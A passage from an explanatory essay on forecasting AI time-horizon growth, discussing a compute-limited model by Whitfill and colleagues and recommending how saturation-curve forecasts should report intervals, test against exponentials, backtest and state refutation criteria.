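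As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks, and they call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The model doesn't need to estimate a ceiling from the horizon data, but its inputs are uncertain. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns to compute, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers as a second source of better algorithms had a smaller effect, with halved compute growth reducing horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. They also assume that AI systems will not speed up AI research enough to make up for scarce compute, which they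 acknowledge others dispute.

The recent pace of progress matters even more. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach one working month (167 hours) in mid-2027, before compute slows on OpenAI's projection. If it started from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the estimate's 95 per cent interval, it would reach that length in late 2027. The slowdown would then not delay that milestone. The faster doubling may not last, especially if it came from one-time increases in spending on reinforcement learning.

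Whitfill and colleagues' dates are therefore no more certain than the inputs, but people can check each input separately. They can track spending on compute before any slowdown appears in the time horizon. The paper's online tool converts any compute path into a forecast.

### What a saturation forecast should report

A forecast should include the whole interval for the ceiling, even if the interval has no upper limit. For the three early readings, that means reporting "above 22, with no upper limit" as well as the best estimate of 100. The forecaster can also give the probability that the ceiling lies above each of several levels. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) similarly uses a survival curve, which gives the probability that the saturation point lies beyond each possible value.

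The interval needs a stated confidence level. Modis points out that forecasters who quote an error of 10 per cent usually mean it at 68 per cent confidence, so the result will fall outside that range about one time in three. At 95 per cent confidence, the same forecast has an error of about 20 per cent.

The forecaster should also fit an exponential to the same data, using the same measure of error. If it fits about as well as the S-curve, the data do not show a ceiling, and any ceiling in the forecast comes from the choice of curve or from outside information.

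Next, the forecaster should hold back the latest readings, forecast them from the earlier ones, and repeat this from several earlier dates. The S-curve should forecast the held-back readings more accurately than both an exponential and a straight line, and its 95 per cent intervals should contain about 95 per cent of them. Passing this test supports forecasts over a similar length of time, but it does not guarantee an accurate ceiling. Lee and colleagues' model did well over four weeks, yet its ceiling was far too low.

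Finally, the forecaster should say in advance what result would refute the forecast. Pearl and Reed could not do this because their exemption for changed circumstances was too broad. Ge and colleagues' single logistic curve implied a ceiling of a little over 200 minutes, so the test could have been a time horizon on the same tasks whose whole 95 per cent interval lay above that ceiling. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is conditional on a slowdown in compute growth, so its test must be too. Their model would fail if compute growth halved for several years and time horizons kept doubling as fast as before. If compute growth never slowed, rapid growth in time horizons would not count against the model.
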